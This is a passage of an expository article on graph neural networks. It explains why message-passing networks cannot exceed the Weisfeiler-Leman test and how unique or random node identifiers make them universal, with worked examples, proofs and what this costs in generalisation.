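# Random features and node identifiers in graph neural networks: universality and its cost in generalisation

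## Why can a message-passing network not tell some graphs apart?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them. In the most common design, the message-passing network, each node repeatedly updates a vector of numbers using its own vector and those of its neighbours. Vasileiou, Jegelka and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks*, list drug design, medium-range weather forecasting and combinatorial optimisation among the uses of graph neural networks. Yet some quite simple graphs differ in ways that no message-passing network can detect, however it is trained. A simple remedy is to attach a random or arbitrary value to each node so that no two nodes look alike. This lets the network tell such graphs apart, but it can then also learn to respond to the values themselves,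 which mean nothing. Whether the remedy is worthwhile depends on what the plain network cannot do and on the drawbacks of the other remedies.

In a molecule, for example, the atoms are nodes and the bonds are edges. Each node has a feature vector, a short list of numbers that can record which element the atom is. In *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) trained networks on QM9, a collection of about 134,000 small organic molecules with 13 computed properties each, such as the energy needed to break the molecule up. The usual quantum-mechanical simulation takes about an hour for one molecule with nine heavy atoms, and their networks were about 300,000 times faster. Predicting one value for a whole molecule is graph-level prediction. Node-level prediction gives an answer for every node, such as the subject of each article in a network of articles.

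### The update, the pooling step and the numbering of nodes

Write $h_v^{(t)}$ for the vector of node $v$ after $t$ rounds, with $h_v^{(0)}$ equal to its features, and $N(v)$ for its neighbours. One round of message passing is

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{UPDATE}_t\Big(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}_t\big(\{\!\{h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\!\}\big)\Big).$$

The double braces stand for a multiset, an unordered collection that may contain the same item several times. AGG condenses the neighbours' vectors into one, commonly by taking their sum, mean or maximum. UPDATE is a small neural network with learned weights, and every node uses the same weights. After $T$ rounds a node's vector depends on everything within $T$ steps of it. For a graph-level prediction, a final pooling step, the readout, turns all the node vectors into one:

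$$h_G = \mathrm{READOUT}\big(\{\!\{h_v^{(T)} : v \in V\}\!\}\big).$$

Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight earlier models fit this scheme. Their version also lets messages depend on edge features, such as bond type.

To store a graph on a computer, somebody has to number its nodes. The edges then become an adjacency matrix $A$, with a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge, and the features become a matrix $X$ with one row per node. The numbering is arbitrary, and a molecule of 20 atoms has $20!$ of them, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. Its energy is the same under all of them. So a graph-level model $F$ should be permutation invariant: for every permutation matrix $P$, which renumbers the nodes,

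$$F(PAP^\top, PX) = F(A, X).$$

A node-level model $f$ should be equivariant, meaning that renumbering the nodes renumbers its outputs in the same way: $f(PAP^\top, PX) = P f(A, X)$. Message passing has both properties by construction, since AGG and READOUT ignore order and all nodes share the same weights. A model without them has to learn from data that numbering is irrelevant. Gilmer and colleagues point to an earlier representation of molecules with this defect, where the training set had to include altered copies of the same molecules to teach the model the symmetry.

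### Two triangles and a hexagon

The indifference to order and the shared weights have a less welcome consequence. Two nodes with equal vectors, whose neighbours also have equal vectors, come out of the next round equal again. An old procedure called colour refinement makes it possible to work out exactly when this happens. It is also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, or 1-WL, and according to *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) people have re-invented it several times. To compare two graphs, run it on both at once:

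1. Give nodes the same colour if they have the same features. If there are no features, all nodes start with one colour.
2. Recolour every node according to the pair (its old colour, the multiset of its neighbours' colours). Different pairs always get different new colours.
3. Count the nodes of each colour in both graphs. If the counts differ, the graphs differ.
4. Otherwise repeat, until a round produces no additional colours. This takes at most as many rounds as the larger graph has nodes.

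On a path of five nodes, the procedure's first round separates the two ends, which have one neighbour each, from the three inner nodes, which have two. The second round separates the middle node, whose neighbours are both inner nodes, from the other two inner nodes, which are each next to an end. The resulting three colours correctly describe the path's structure.

Two separate triangles, taken as one graph, differ from a single ring of six nodes, but the procedure cannot tell them apart. Both graphs have six nodes and six edges, and all twelve nodes start white. In the first round every node has the same description, "white, with two white neighbours", so all twelve turn the same new colour, say grey. Each graph now has six grey nodes. A second round would only repeat this with a different colour name, so the procedure stops with the verdict "possibly isomorphic", meaning possibly the same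 graph up to renumbering. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (Nerem, Black and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair as a building block for much harder pairs.

A message-passing network cannot tell the two triangles from the hexagon either. If every node starts at 1 and each round adds the neighbours' values to the node's own, every node holds 3 after one round, 9 after two and 27 after three. The sums over all nodes are 18, 54 and 162 for both graphs. More complicated functions would produce different numbers, but they would still be the same for both graphs.

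Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, attributes this weakness to the inability to identify which node a particular message came from. In a triangle, a message that travels three steps in one direction returns to the node where it started. In the hexagon, it reaches the opposite node. A node that could recognise its own message could therefore tell the two graphs apart. Without that ability, a node can gather only its computation tree, which consists of its neighbours, their neighbours, and so on, with repeat visits drawn as new nodes. Every node in both graphs has the same tree, which splits into two branches at every step.

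### Why colour refinement is a ceiling

In October 2018, two groups posted proofs that this is general, and their papers appeared at conferences in 2019. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2018) and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural* (Morris, Ritzert and colleagues, 2018) showed that if a message-passing network gives two graphs different outputs, colour refinement distinguishes them too. The proof below shows that whenever two nodes have the same colour after $t$ rounds, they also have the same vector after $t$ rounds.

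At $t = 0$ this holds because colours and vectors both come from the features. Suppose it holds at $t$, and take two nodes with the same colour at $t+1$. Refinement never gives one colour to two different descriptions, so these nodes had the same colour at $t$ and the same multiset of neighbour colours. By assumption, they also had equal vectors and equal multisets of neighbour vectors at $t$. The network applies the same AGG and UPDATE to both nodes, so their vectors are equal at $t+1$. Two graphs with the same count of every colour therefore have the same multiset of node vectors, and READOUT returns the same result for both.

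The argument holds for any weights, vector width or amount of training data, so changing these cannot help. Adding layers does not help either once the colours have stabilised. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) concludes that, in practice, exceeding the bound requires changing what the network operates on.

Both groups also proved a converse: some message-passing networks can distinguish every pair of graphs that colour refinement can. Xu and colleagues showed that it is enough for AGG, UPDATE and READOUT to be injective, meaning that they never map different inputs to the same output. A sum over suitably transformed neighbour vectors can be injective. A mean cannot, since the neighbourhoods $\{a, b\}$ and $\{a, a, b, b\}$ have the same average, and neither can a maximum, which ignores repetition. The difference is large in practice. When Xu and colleagues classified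 Reddit discussion threads, represented as graphs whose nodes all had identical features, networks that averaged over neighbours scored 50.0% with two classes and 20.0% with five, which is chance level. Their best network with sums scored 92.4% and 57.5%. Many networks in use are therefore much weaker than colour refinement, and changing the aggregation fixes that, but no choice of aggregation lets a message-passing network tell the triangles from the hexagon.

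Jegelka collects results showing that colour refinement separates almost all graphs drawn uniformly at random, and any two different trees, but fails on regular graphs, where every node has the same number of neighbours, if their size and degree match and the features don't help. It also fails on some real molecules. Sato (2020), in *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks*, gives the example of decalin and bicyclopentyl, both C₁₀H₁₈. Each has two carbon atoms bonded to three other carbons, and these two are bonded to each other. The remaining eight carbons form two chains of four. In decalin each chain runs from one of the special carbons to the other, which makes two fused six-membered rings. In bicyclopentyl each chain returns to the carbon it left, which makes two five-membered rings joined by a bond. Colour refinement confuses these molecules just as it confuses two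 triangles with a hexagon, and since both molecules are connected graphs, the failure isn't caused by the triangles being disconnected. These examples don't show how common such pairs are in a dataset, and a pair does harm only if its two members need different answers.

This limit also affects node-level predictions. Morris and colleagues describe a graph made of a triangle and a separate four-node ring. All seven nodes get the same colour, so no message-passing network can mark the ones that lie in a triangle. These networks also cannot count triangles, a standard measure in social network analysis. Jegelka lists properties they cannot determine, including the length of the shortest cycle, the diameter and the total number of cycles.

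### Higher-order networks and their memory bill

The direct way past the ceiling is to colour groups of nodes. The $k$-dimensional version of the algorithm, $k$-WL, gives a colour to every ordered $k$-tuple of nodes. The starting colour records which of the $k$ nodes are joined to which. In each round a tuple collects the colours of all the tuples that result from swapping one of its entries for any node of the graph. With $k = 3$ our example falls immediately: the two triangles contain 12 ordered triples in which all three nodes are joined, and the hexagon contains none. Higher-order networks imitate this procedure with learned vectors in place of colours. No fixed $k$ is enough for all graphs, since for every $k \geq 2$ there are pairs that $k$-WL misses and $(k+1)$-WL separates. (Authors number these procedures inconsistently. What Morris and colleagues call 3-WL has the same power as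 what the literature on graph isomorphism calls 2-WL.)

The extra power can greatly reduce prediction error. On twelve QM9 properties, the hierarchical networks of Morris and colleagues, which worked with groups of up to three atoms, cut the mean absolute error by an average of 54.45% compared with a plain message-passing network. The error fell by about 95% or more on four energy-related targets, but did not fall at all on one of the electronic properties. The hierarchical networks also had more parameters, but adding layers to the plain network to match their parameter count did not improve it.

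The trouble with networks that operate on $k$-tuples of nodes is storage, because a graph of $n$ nodes has $n^k$ ordered $k$-tuples and memory grows as $n^k$. For 1,000 nodes and vectors of 64 four-byte numbers, a message-passing network stores 256 kilobytes per layer, while a network on triples stores 256 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cited limited GPU memory when they replaced ordered tuples with unordered sets. For triples, this reduces memory by roughly a factor of six, but the growth rate stays the same. Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Power of Graph Neural Networks with Random Node Initialization*, observe that message-passing networks have remained the standard despite their limits because higher-order networks are so demanding.

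Researchers have therefore looked for a method that keeps one vector per node. Identifiers are the obvious candidate, and *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) lists adding them to the input features as one of three ways to distinguish graphs that standard message passing cannot.

### What it means to generalise

Memory use is only one of the drawbacks. In *Weisfeiler and Leman go sparse*, Morris and Rattan (2019) called it an open problem to design methods of this family that are at once expressive, scalable and free of overfitting. Explaining overfitting requires a few terms from learning theory.

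A loss function measures how wrong a single prediction is, for example by the squared difference from the true value. The training error is the average loss over the $N$ examples used to fit the network. The test error is the average loss over examples kept out of the fitting, and it estimates the expected loss, the average over the whole distribution the examples come from. Vasileiou and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the distance between expected and training loss,

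$$|\ell_{\mathrm{exp}}(f) - \ell_{\mathrm{emp}}(f)|,$$

and a network overfits when it does well on the training examples and badly on new ones. The experiments of Xu and colleagues show how far the two can diverge. One of their baselines was a classifier that simply counts the colours from colour refinement. It fitted the training graphs at least as well as any of the neural networks on all the datasets, yet on the two-class Reddit task it scored 81.0% on unseen threads against 92.4% for the best network.

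Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to bring the error on unseen data down to a chosen level with a chosen probability. One classical way to bound it uses the VC dimension $d$ of a class of models: the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible combination. As *WL meet VC* (2023) states the result for graph networks, a number of examples of order

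$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(d \ln\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + \ln\big(\tfrac{1}{\delta} + 1\big)\Big)$$

keeps the gap below $\varepsilon$ for every network in the class, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For message-passing networks $d$ has a direct meaning. Vasileiou and colleagues report that, on graphs of bounded size with yes-or-no features, the VC dimension of sufficiently wide networks with $L$ layers equals the largest number of graphs that colour refinement can tell apart in $L$ rounds. The triangles and the hexagon add one to that number between them. A class of networks that can separate them, and label each as it likes, can have a larger $d$, and the bound then asks for more examples. It is a worst-case bound over all data distributions, so the number of examples a particular task needs may be far smaller.

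## How do identifiers let the network see what it missed?

Suppose the nodes of the hexagon are numbered 1 to 6 around the ring, and those of the two triangles 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6. In the first round of message passing, every node sends its number to its neighbours. In the second, it sends every number it has collected so far. Node 1 of the hexagon first receives 2 and 6 and then, through them, 3 and 5, so it ends up with {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}. Node 1 of the triangles receives 2 and 3 in the first round and nothing new in the second. Every node of the hexagon collects five different identifiers, and every node of the triangles collects three. The totals over all nodes are 30 and 18, so a graph-level prediction can now separate the two graphs.

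An ordinary message-passing network can do this counting. If identifier $i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, AGG can take the maximum in each position over the neighbours, and UPDATE can take the maximum of that and the node's own vector. After two rounds, a node's vector has a 1 for every identifier that has reached it, and the sum of its entries is the count. Maximum aggregation ignores repetition, which makes it weak on graphs without identifiers, but here it ensures that each identifier is counted only once.

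The numbering was arbitrary, so it is worth trying another.

| Graph and numbering | Node | Received in round one | Set after round two | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles 1-2-3 and 4-5-6 | 1 | 2, 3 | {1, 2, 3} | 3 |
| Triangles 4-1-6 and 2-5-3 | 4 | 1, 6 | {1, 4, 6} | 3 |
| Hexagon 1-2-3-4-5-6 | 1 | 2, 6 | {1, 2, 3, 5, 6} | 5 |
| Hexagon 4-1-6-2-5-3 | 4 | 1, 3 | {1, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 5 |

Renumbering the nodes changes the messages but not the counts. Let $S(v)$ be the set of nodes within two steps of $v$. If the assignment $a$ gives every node a different identifier, then $v$ collects $a(S(v))$, which has as many elements as $S(v)$. The count is therefore identifier invariant, meaning that it is the same under every such assignment. The architecture does not enforce this invariance. A network could also learn the rule "hexagon if 1 and 6 are neighbours", which is right for both graphs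 under the first numbering but wrong for the triangles under the second.

Colour refinement still limits what the network can distinguish, by the same proof as before, but it now starts from individualised graphs, whose nodes all have different colours. One round is enough to separate the triangles from the hexagon, because node 1 has neighbours {2, 3} in the triangles and {2, 6} in the hexagon. For the same reason, colour refinement now also separates two copies of the hexagon that are numbered differently, which is undesirable because they are the same graph.

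### A three-layer test for triangles

Node-level questions work similarly. To find out whether it lies in a triangle, a node needs to know whether two of its neighbours are neighbours of each other. Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, build a network that does this in three layers. With $e_u$ for the one-hot vector of node $u$, the test goes as follows:

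1. Every node sends its identifier, and each node adds up what it receives: $s_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} e_u$. This vector marks the neighbours of $v$.
2. Every node passes its $s$ on, and each node compares the incoming vectors with its own: $t_v = \sum_{u \in N(v)} \langle s_u, s_v \rangle$. The product $\langle s_u, s_v \rangle$ counts the neighbours that $u$ and $v$ have in common.
3. Each node outputs 1 if $t_v$ exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

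Each common neighbour of $v$ and its neighbour $u$ completes a triangle, and the sum counts each triangle twice, once for each corner other than $v$. For node 1 of the triangle 1-2-3, $s_1$ marks nodes 2 and 3, $s_2$ marks 1 and 3, and $s_3$ marks 1 and 2, so $t_1 = 1 + 1 = 2$. In the hexagon, $s_1$ marks 2 and 6, while its neighbours' vectors mark 1, 3 and 5, so $t_1 = 0$. A threshold of 1 therefore separates the two cases. It also marks the right nodes in the graph made of a triangle and a four-node ring, which no plain network could do. Here too, the first two layers compute quantities that depend on the identifier assignment, and only the final answer is independent of it.

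Each node's vector needs at least as many entries as the graph has nodes. For a graph of 1,000 nodes, the vectors take up 4 megabytes per layer. That is sixteen times what the plain network in the earlier comparison stores, but a tiny fraction of what a network that works on triples of nodes needs.

When the identifiers are single real numbers, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues first pass each one through $n$ or more fixed nonlinear functions, chosen so that different numbers become nearly perpendicular vectors. They present the construction as valid for any set of distinct identifiers. Our two graphs show that this claim is too strong for one fixed network with continuous functions. Suppose such a network gives a positive output exactly for nodes in a triangle. Its output is then positive for every node of a triangle numbered 1, 2, 3. If we number the hexagon 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 around the ring,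 every node receives the same values as its counterpart in the triangle, so its output is positive too. Changing the second 1, 2, 3 to 1.001, 2.001, 3.001 makes all six identifiers distinct. But if the shift is small enough, the outputs stay positive because the functions are continuous, and the network wrongly classifies the hexagon's nodes as belonging to triangles.

Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*. They require a network to give the same answer for every choice of distinct real identifiers, with a strictly positive output for yes and a strictly negative one for no. Under these rules, networks with continuous functions can answer no more questions with identifiers than without. If discontinuous functions are allowed, networks with sum aggregation can answer every yes-or-no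 question about a node that depends only on its surroundings up to a fixed distance. In practice, the obstacle is easy to avoid by using identifiers that keep a minimum distance from one another, such as whole numbers or multiples of 0.01, because a continuous function can then check whether two of them are equal.

### From triangles to any computable function

With more rounds of message passing, a node can build a map of the entire graph. Each message lists edges by the identifiers of their endpoints, so the node can combine lists from different neighbours by matching the identifiers they share. Without identifiers, it can build only a computation tree.

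Andreas Loukas made this precise in *What graph neural networks cannot learn* (2019), by matching message-passing networks with the LOCAL model of distributed computing. In that model every node is a computer with its own identifier. In each round it exchanges messages of any length with its neighbours and then calculates for as long as it likes. One layer of the network corresponds to one round, so a network with $d$ layers can compute what a $d$-round algorithm can. Such networks can therefore compute every computable function of a connected graph, under four conditions:

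- every node has a unique identifier;
- the message and update functions are Turing-complete, which means that they can carry out any computation;
- the depth is at least the graph's diameter, the largest number of steps between any two nodes;
- the width, the number of entries in a node's vector, has no limit.

Decalin and bicyclopentyl, the two molecules that colour refinement confuses, both have diameter 5, so the depth condition is easy to meet for them. The width condition is much harder to meet, because a graph of 1,000 nodes can have up to 499,500 edges and each node would have to hold the full list. The small neural network that usually serves as UPDATE is also not Turing-complete. One way to relax the fixed depth is to repeat a layer as often as the graph requires. Nerem and colleagues cite a result that recurrent networks of this kind, given random features, can simulate any polynomial-time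 graph algorithm on connected graphs in polynomial time.

Loukas's paper also covers networks of limited width. A real network stores each number with finite precision, so a layer of width $w$ can send only about $w \log n$ bits along an edge. Researchers in distributed computing had already proved how many rounds certain problems take when messages are that short, and those bounds carry over. To detect whether a graph contains a ring of $k$ nodes, depth $d$ and width $w$ must satisfy

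$$d \cdot w = \Omega\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\log n}\right) \text{ for even } k \geq 4, \qquad d \cdot w = \Omega\!\left(\frac{n}{\log n}\right) \text{ for odd } k \geq 5.$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times this, as $n$ grows". These bounds apply even to networks with identifiers. They do not cover triangles, so they do not conflict with the test above. They are also worst-case bounds, which means that some graphs of each size are this hard, but typical ones may not be.

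In *How hard is to distinguish graphs with graph neural networks?*, Loukas (2020) studies the task of recognising which graph the input is, regardless of how its nodes are numbered. He splits the nodes into two groups and measures how much information can pass between them. This communication capacity is at most the number of edges between the groups times the message sizes summed over all layers, plus any memory that all nodes share. To solve the task, it must grow at least in proportion to $n$ for trees and to $n^2$ for connected graphs in general, on average as well as in the worst case, with or without identifiers. The requirement is quadratic for connected graphs because each half has on the order of $n^2$ possible edges and the answer depends on both halves. If a single edge joins the two halves of a 1,000-node graph, depth times width must be about a million, up to a constant factor.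 Across 420 trained networks and 12 tasks of this kind, accuracy depended strongly on capacity.

So identifiers remove one obstacle, the symmetry between nodes, and leave the ordinary one of size.

### Where the identifiers come from

The one-hot index used so far ties the length of the input to the number of nodes. Sato points out that a network built this way accepts graphs of only one size, unless the largest size is known in advance and smaller graphs are padded with dummy nodes. Relational Pooling, which averages a network's output over all numberings, has the same problem. Padding is only a partial fix. If the vectors have 100 positions but the training graphs have 20 nodes numbered from 1, no training example uses positions 21 to 100. In a 100-node test graph, 80 nodes then use weights that the training data never affected.

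A scalar index gives each node a single number, so the network accepts a graph of any size. But node 73 of the larger graph has a value more than three times as high as any in training, and the network's response to it is unpredictable. Dividing the index by $n$ keeps all values between 0 and 1 but narrows the gap between consecutive nodes from 0.05 to 0.01, a smaller difference than the network had to resolve in training.

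Random values avoid both problems, because the values for a larger graph come from the same range as those for a smaller one. But if each training graph keeps the same values throughout training, the network can learn to recognise individual graphs by those values, which does not help on a new graph of any size. Consistency across graphs matters for indices too. In a cycle-detection experiment in *What graph neural networks cannot learn*, networks solved the task when the one-hot identifiers were consistent from graph to graph, but did not generalise when the identifiers were reassigned for each graph.

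The remaining option is to redraw the values every time the network runs, in training and in use. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2020) do this in *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks*, and so do Abboud and colleagues, who proved that such networks are universal on graphs of a fixed size. The network then has no fixed values to memorise, but its output becomes random, so the same molecule can get different predictions on two passes. A larger test graph brings no unfamiliar values, but more nodes draw from the same range, so some may draw the same value.

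### How often do random identifiers collide?

Suppose $n$ nodes each draw one of $C$ equally likely values, independently. Any given pair coincides with probability $1/C$, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so

$$P(\text{at least one collision}) \leq \frac{n(n-1)}{2C}.$$

For 20 nodes and 1,000 values the bound is $190/1{,}000 = 0.19$, and the exact probability that at least two nodes share a value is 0.174. Keeping the bound at 1% takes 19,000 values for 20 nodes and about 50 million for 1,000 nodes, because the number needed grows with the square of the number of nodes. Adding a second random feature also lowers the bound. Two independent draws from 1,000 values are equivalent to one draw from a million, which cuts the bound for 20 nodes to 0.00019. Random real numbers would coincide with probability zero, but a computer can represent only finitely many. With 32 random bits per node, the bound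 reaches one half at roughly 65,000 nodes.

Collisions harm the triangle test less than one would expect from these figures, because they can only cause false alarms. If a triangle is real, the true match still adds to $t_v$, so the network detects it. The network can therefore make several passes with fresh random values and report a triangle only if every pass finds one. If each pass has a 20% chance of a false alarm, five passes reduce that chance to about 0.03%.

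Collisions between distant nodes don't affect the test. If every node has three neighbours, the test for one node involves only that node, its neighbours and their neighbours, which is at most ten nodes. Of the 45 pairs among them, only 21 can make the test detect a triangle that isn't there. These pair a neighbour with either the node itself or a node two steps away. With 100 possible values, the chance of a false detection for that node is at most 21% per pass, regardless of the size of the graph.

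### Local patterns in graphs of any size

Sato and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem. It assumes a maximum degree $\Delta$ (the largest number of neighbours any node may have), a distance $L$ and a finite set of possible node features. A local pattern is a small graph with a marked centre, and a collection of patterns might be all surroundings in which the centre lies in a triangle, or all those that contain a certain chemical group. For any such collection, there are a probability $p > 0$ and a set of network weights that detect the patterns whenever no random value has probability above $p$. With high probability, the network outputs more than 0.5 for a node whose surroundings up to distance $L$ match a pattern, and less than 0.5 for any other node. The same weights work for every graph within the degree limit, however large.

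The proof has three steps.

1. Fewer than $\Delta^{L+2}$ nodes lie within $L$ steps of any node. Setting $p = \varepsilon\,\Delta^{-2(L+2)}$ therefore keeps the chance of a collision among them below $\varepsilon$, and $n$ does not appear in the formula.
2. If the nearby values all differ, the computation tree folds back into the real neighbourhood. Each distinct value becomes one node, and an edge joins two values wherever one appears among the neighbours of the other.
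3. With bounded degree and finitely many features and values, only finitely many trees are possible. The sum-based network of Xu and colleagues can give each of them a different vector, and a final layer can assign each vector the right answer.

The constant in the first step is larger than necessary. For $\Delta = 3$, $L = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it gives 65,610 values, while directly counting the pairs among ten nodes gives 450.

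Sato and colleagues drew their random features from just 100 values, the multiples of 0.01 from 0 to 0.99. They trained networks to mark the nodes that lie in triangles, using 1,000 random graphs of 20 nodes with three neighbours each. The probability that at least two nodes share a value is 87% in a graph of that size, and at 100 nodes it is practically certain that some do. The networks nonetheless did almost equally well at both sizes. The area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the network ranks a random node in a triangle above a random node outside one, was 0.908 on new graphs of 20 nodes and 0.926 on graphs of 100 nodes. The same network without random features scored 0.500, which is chance. This is good evidence that identifiers need to be unique only locally. The scores are some way short of the near-perfect detection in the theorem, which guarantees that suitable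 weights exist but not that training finds them.

### Choosing between identical nodes

Some problems require different outputs for nodes that look exactly alike. A dominating set is a set of nodes such that every node is in the set or next to a member of it. In the hexagon, two opposite nodes are enough. A plain network gives all six nodes the same output, so it has to select all six to get a dominating set, three times as many as necessary. A matching is a set of edges that share no nodes. The hexagon has a matching with three edges, but a plain network must select either all six edges, which do not form a matching, or none.

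Random values break such ties. The approximation ratio measures how far a solution can be from the best one in the worst case: how many times too large for a dominating set, or too small for a matching. With $H(k) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$, and $\varepsilon$ as small as one likes, the ratios that Sato and colleagues report are these:

| Problem | Plain network | With random features | Best polynomial-time algorithm |
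|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum dominating set | $\Delta + 1$ | $H(\Delta+1) + \varepsilon$ | $H(\Delta+1) - \tfrac12$ |
| Maximum matching | unbounded | $1 + \varepsilon$ | 1 |

The ratio for dominating sets falls from 4 to about 2.08 when $\Delta = 3$, and from 11 to about 3.02 when $\Delta = 10$. No efficient algorithm can do much better as $\Delta$ grows, because the known lower bound on the ratio is close to $\ln \Delta$.

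The network imitates a greedy algorithm, which builds the set by repeatedly adding the node that covers the most uncovered nodes and uses the random values to break ties. On the hexagon, all six nodes tie at first because each covers three. The algorithm picks one using the random values, then adds the opposite node, which covers the remaining three, and stops with the optimal two. Whether a node joins the set depends only on nearby nodes that come before it in the order, which depend in turn on nearby nodes that come before them. With high probability, these chains end after a number of steps that does not depend on the graph's size, so a network of fixed depth can follow them. For matchings, the network imitates an algorithm that starts with no edges and repeatedly improves the matching along short paths.

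Collisions could spoil the result here, so Sato and colleagues add any node whose value is repeated within $L$ steps to the dominating set. In the matching problem, they leave out the edges near a collision. The solution is then always valid, and with few enough collisions it is only slightly worse.

They also trained networks to reproduce the greedy algorithm's choices, which took ten layers of width 1,024 and 50,000 passes through the training data. The networks scored 0.807 on graphs of 20 nodes and 0.810 on graphs of 100 nodes. Without random features, the scores were again 0.500. These scores measure node-by-node agreement with the greedy choices, so they show that the networks learned part of the algorithm but do not measure the approximation ratio.

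## In what sense are these networks universal?

The theorem about local patterns applies to graphs of any size, but only to properties that depend on a node's surroundings up to a fixed distance. Some properties depend on the whole graph, such as whether it is connected or whether its nodes can be coloured with three colours so that no two neighbours share one. Abboud and colleagues proved a theorem that covers these and all other graph properties, but only for graphs up to a size fixed in advance.

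Let $\mathcal{G}_n$ be the set of graphs with at most $n$ nodes and no features, and let $f$ be any invariant function that assigns a real number to each of them. For all $\varepsilon, \delta > 0$ there is a message-passing network with random node features whose output $\mathcal{X}(G)$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(|f(G) - \mathcal{X}(G)| \leq \varepsilon\big) \geq 1 - \delta \quad \text{for every } G \in \mathcal{G}_n.$$

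The probability is only over the random features, so the guarantee holds for every graph in the set, not just typical ones. But the network may depend on $n$, $f$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and a yes-or-no function, a single pass gives the right answer at least 90% of the time, and a majority vote over five passes does so more than 99% of the time. Individual passes may disagree, but *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* points out that the output is still invariant as a random variable.

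There are 12,293,434 different graphs with at most ten nodes. For $n = 10$, the function $f$ is therefore a table with that many entries, and the theorem holds even if they follow no pattern. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the network, so it also covers properties that take an enormous amount of time to compute.

These networks have a global readout, which the plain ones lack. In every round, each node receives an aggregate of all the node vectors in the graph as well as its neighbours' vectors. This lets information pass between disconnected components, such as the two triangles. Without random features, the readout can't distinguish the two triangles from the hexagon, because all the node vectors in both graphs are equal.

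### Turning random numbers into codes

In the proof, each node $v$ draws one number $r_v$ uniformly between 0 and 1. The first layer compares it with a series of evenly spaced thresholds and records the results as a code of zeros and ones. With $c = \lceil 2/\delta \rceil$ and $k = c^2 n^3$, entry $j$ of the code is

$$x_{vj} = \sigma\Big(k\, r_v - (j-1)\frac{k}{c\,n^2}\Big), \qquad j = 1, \dots, c\,n^2.$$

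The function $\sigma$ returns 0 for negative inputs, 1 for inputs above 1, and the input itself in between. For $n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this gives $c = 20$, 2,000 thresholds and $k = 400{,}000$, so entry $j$ is $\sigma(400{,}000\, r_v - 200(j-1))$. A node whose random number $r_v$ is 0.3721 gets 745 ones followed by 1,255 zeros. The number of ones shows which of 2,000 equal intervals contains $r_v$.

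This can go wrong in two ways:

- **A fraction in the code.** If $r_v$ lies just above a threshold, in a strip of width $1/k$, then $\sigma$ returns a fraction. This has probability $1/k$ for each node and threshold. The union bound, which simply adds up the probabilities of all the ways to fail, gives $n \cdot c\,n^2 / k = 1/c$. In the example, that is $10 \times 2{,}000 / 400{,}000 = 0.05$.
- **Two equal codes.** Two given nodes fall into the same interval with probability $1/(c\,n^2)$. There are fewer than $n^2$ pairs, so the union bound gives $n^2/(c\,n^2) = 1/c$, or $100/2{,}000 = 0.05$.

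Together these add up to at most $2/c \leq \delta$, which is 0.1 here. In all other cases the nodes have distinct binary codes, so the graph is individualised. The bound is loose, since ten nodes form only 45 pairs, which lowers the second 0.05 to 0.0225.

The proof needs this small chance of failure. The network is continuous, so by the result of Soeteman and colleagues it would gain nothing from identifiers if it had to be right for every choice of distinct real numbers. The proof allows errors when two of the numbers are too close together or one is too close to a threshold, which rarely happens.

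### A sentence for every graph

The next step is to describe graphs in a formal language called two-variable logic with counting. Its formulas can express that two nodes are joined or that a node has a certain code. They can combine statements with "and", "or" and "not", and can begin with "there are at least $m$ nodes $x$ such that". They may use only two variables, $x$ and $y$, but can reuse each one.

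Two graphs satisfy the same sentences of this logic exactly when colour refinement fails to distinguish them. On graphs without codes, no sentence can express that three nodes are all joined to one another, because that would take a third variable. Two variables are enough if the three nodes have unique codes. If only one node has code $a$, one has $b$ and one has $c$, then "the node with code $a$ is joined to the node with code $b$" needs only two variables, as do the matching statements for $b$ and $c$ and for $a$ and $c$. Combined with "and", these three statements describe a triangle.

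An entire individualised graph can be described in the same way. For a hexagon with codes 1 to 6, the sentence has three parts:

1. For each of the six codes, exactly one node has it.
2. For each of the 15 pairs of codes, the two nodes are joined (six pairs) or not joined (nine pairs).
3. The graph has exactly six nodes.

Only the hexagon with these codes satisfies all of this. Abboud and colleagues' sentence lacks the third part, so a larger graph made of the hexagon and extra nodes with other codes would also satisfy it. This matters because $\mathcal{G}_n$ contains graphs of different sizes. The omission is easy to fix, since the logic can count nodes with a single variable.

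For a yes-or-no function $f$, we join with "or" the sentences for all individualised graphs whose underlying graph has $f = 1$. There are finitely many of these sentences because there are finitely many graphs and codes. The combined sentence is true of a coded graph exactly when $f$ is 1 on the underlying graph, whichever codes the nodes drew. This is a brute-force construction, since it includes every possible coding of every relevant graph. A single ten-node graph without symmetries has about $10^{33}$ codings with 2,000 codes.

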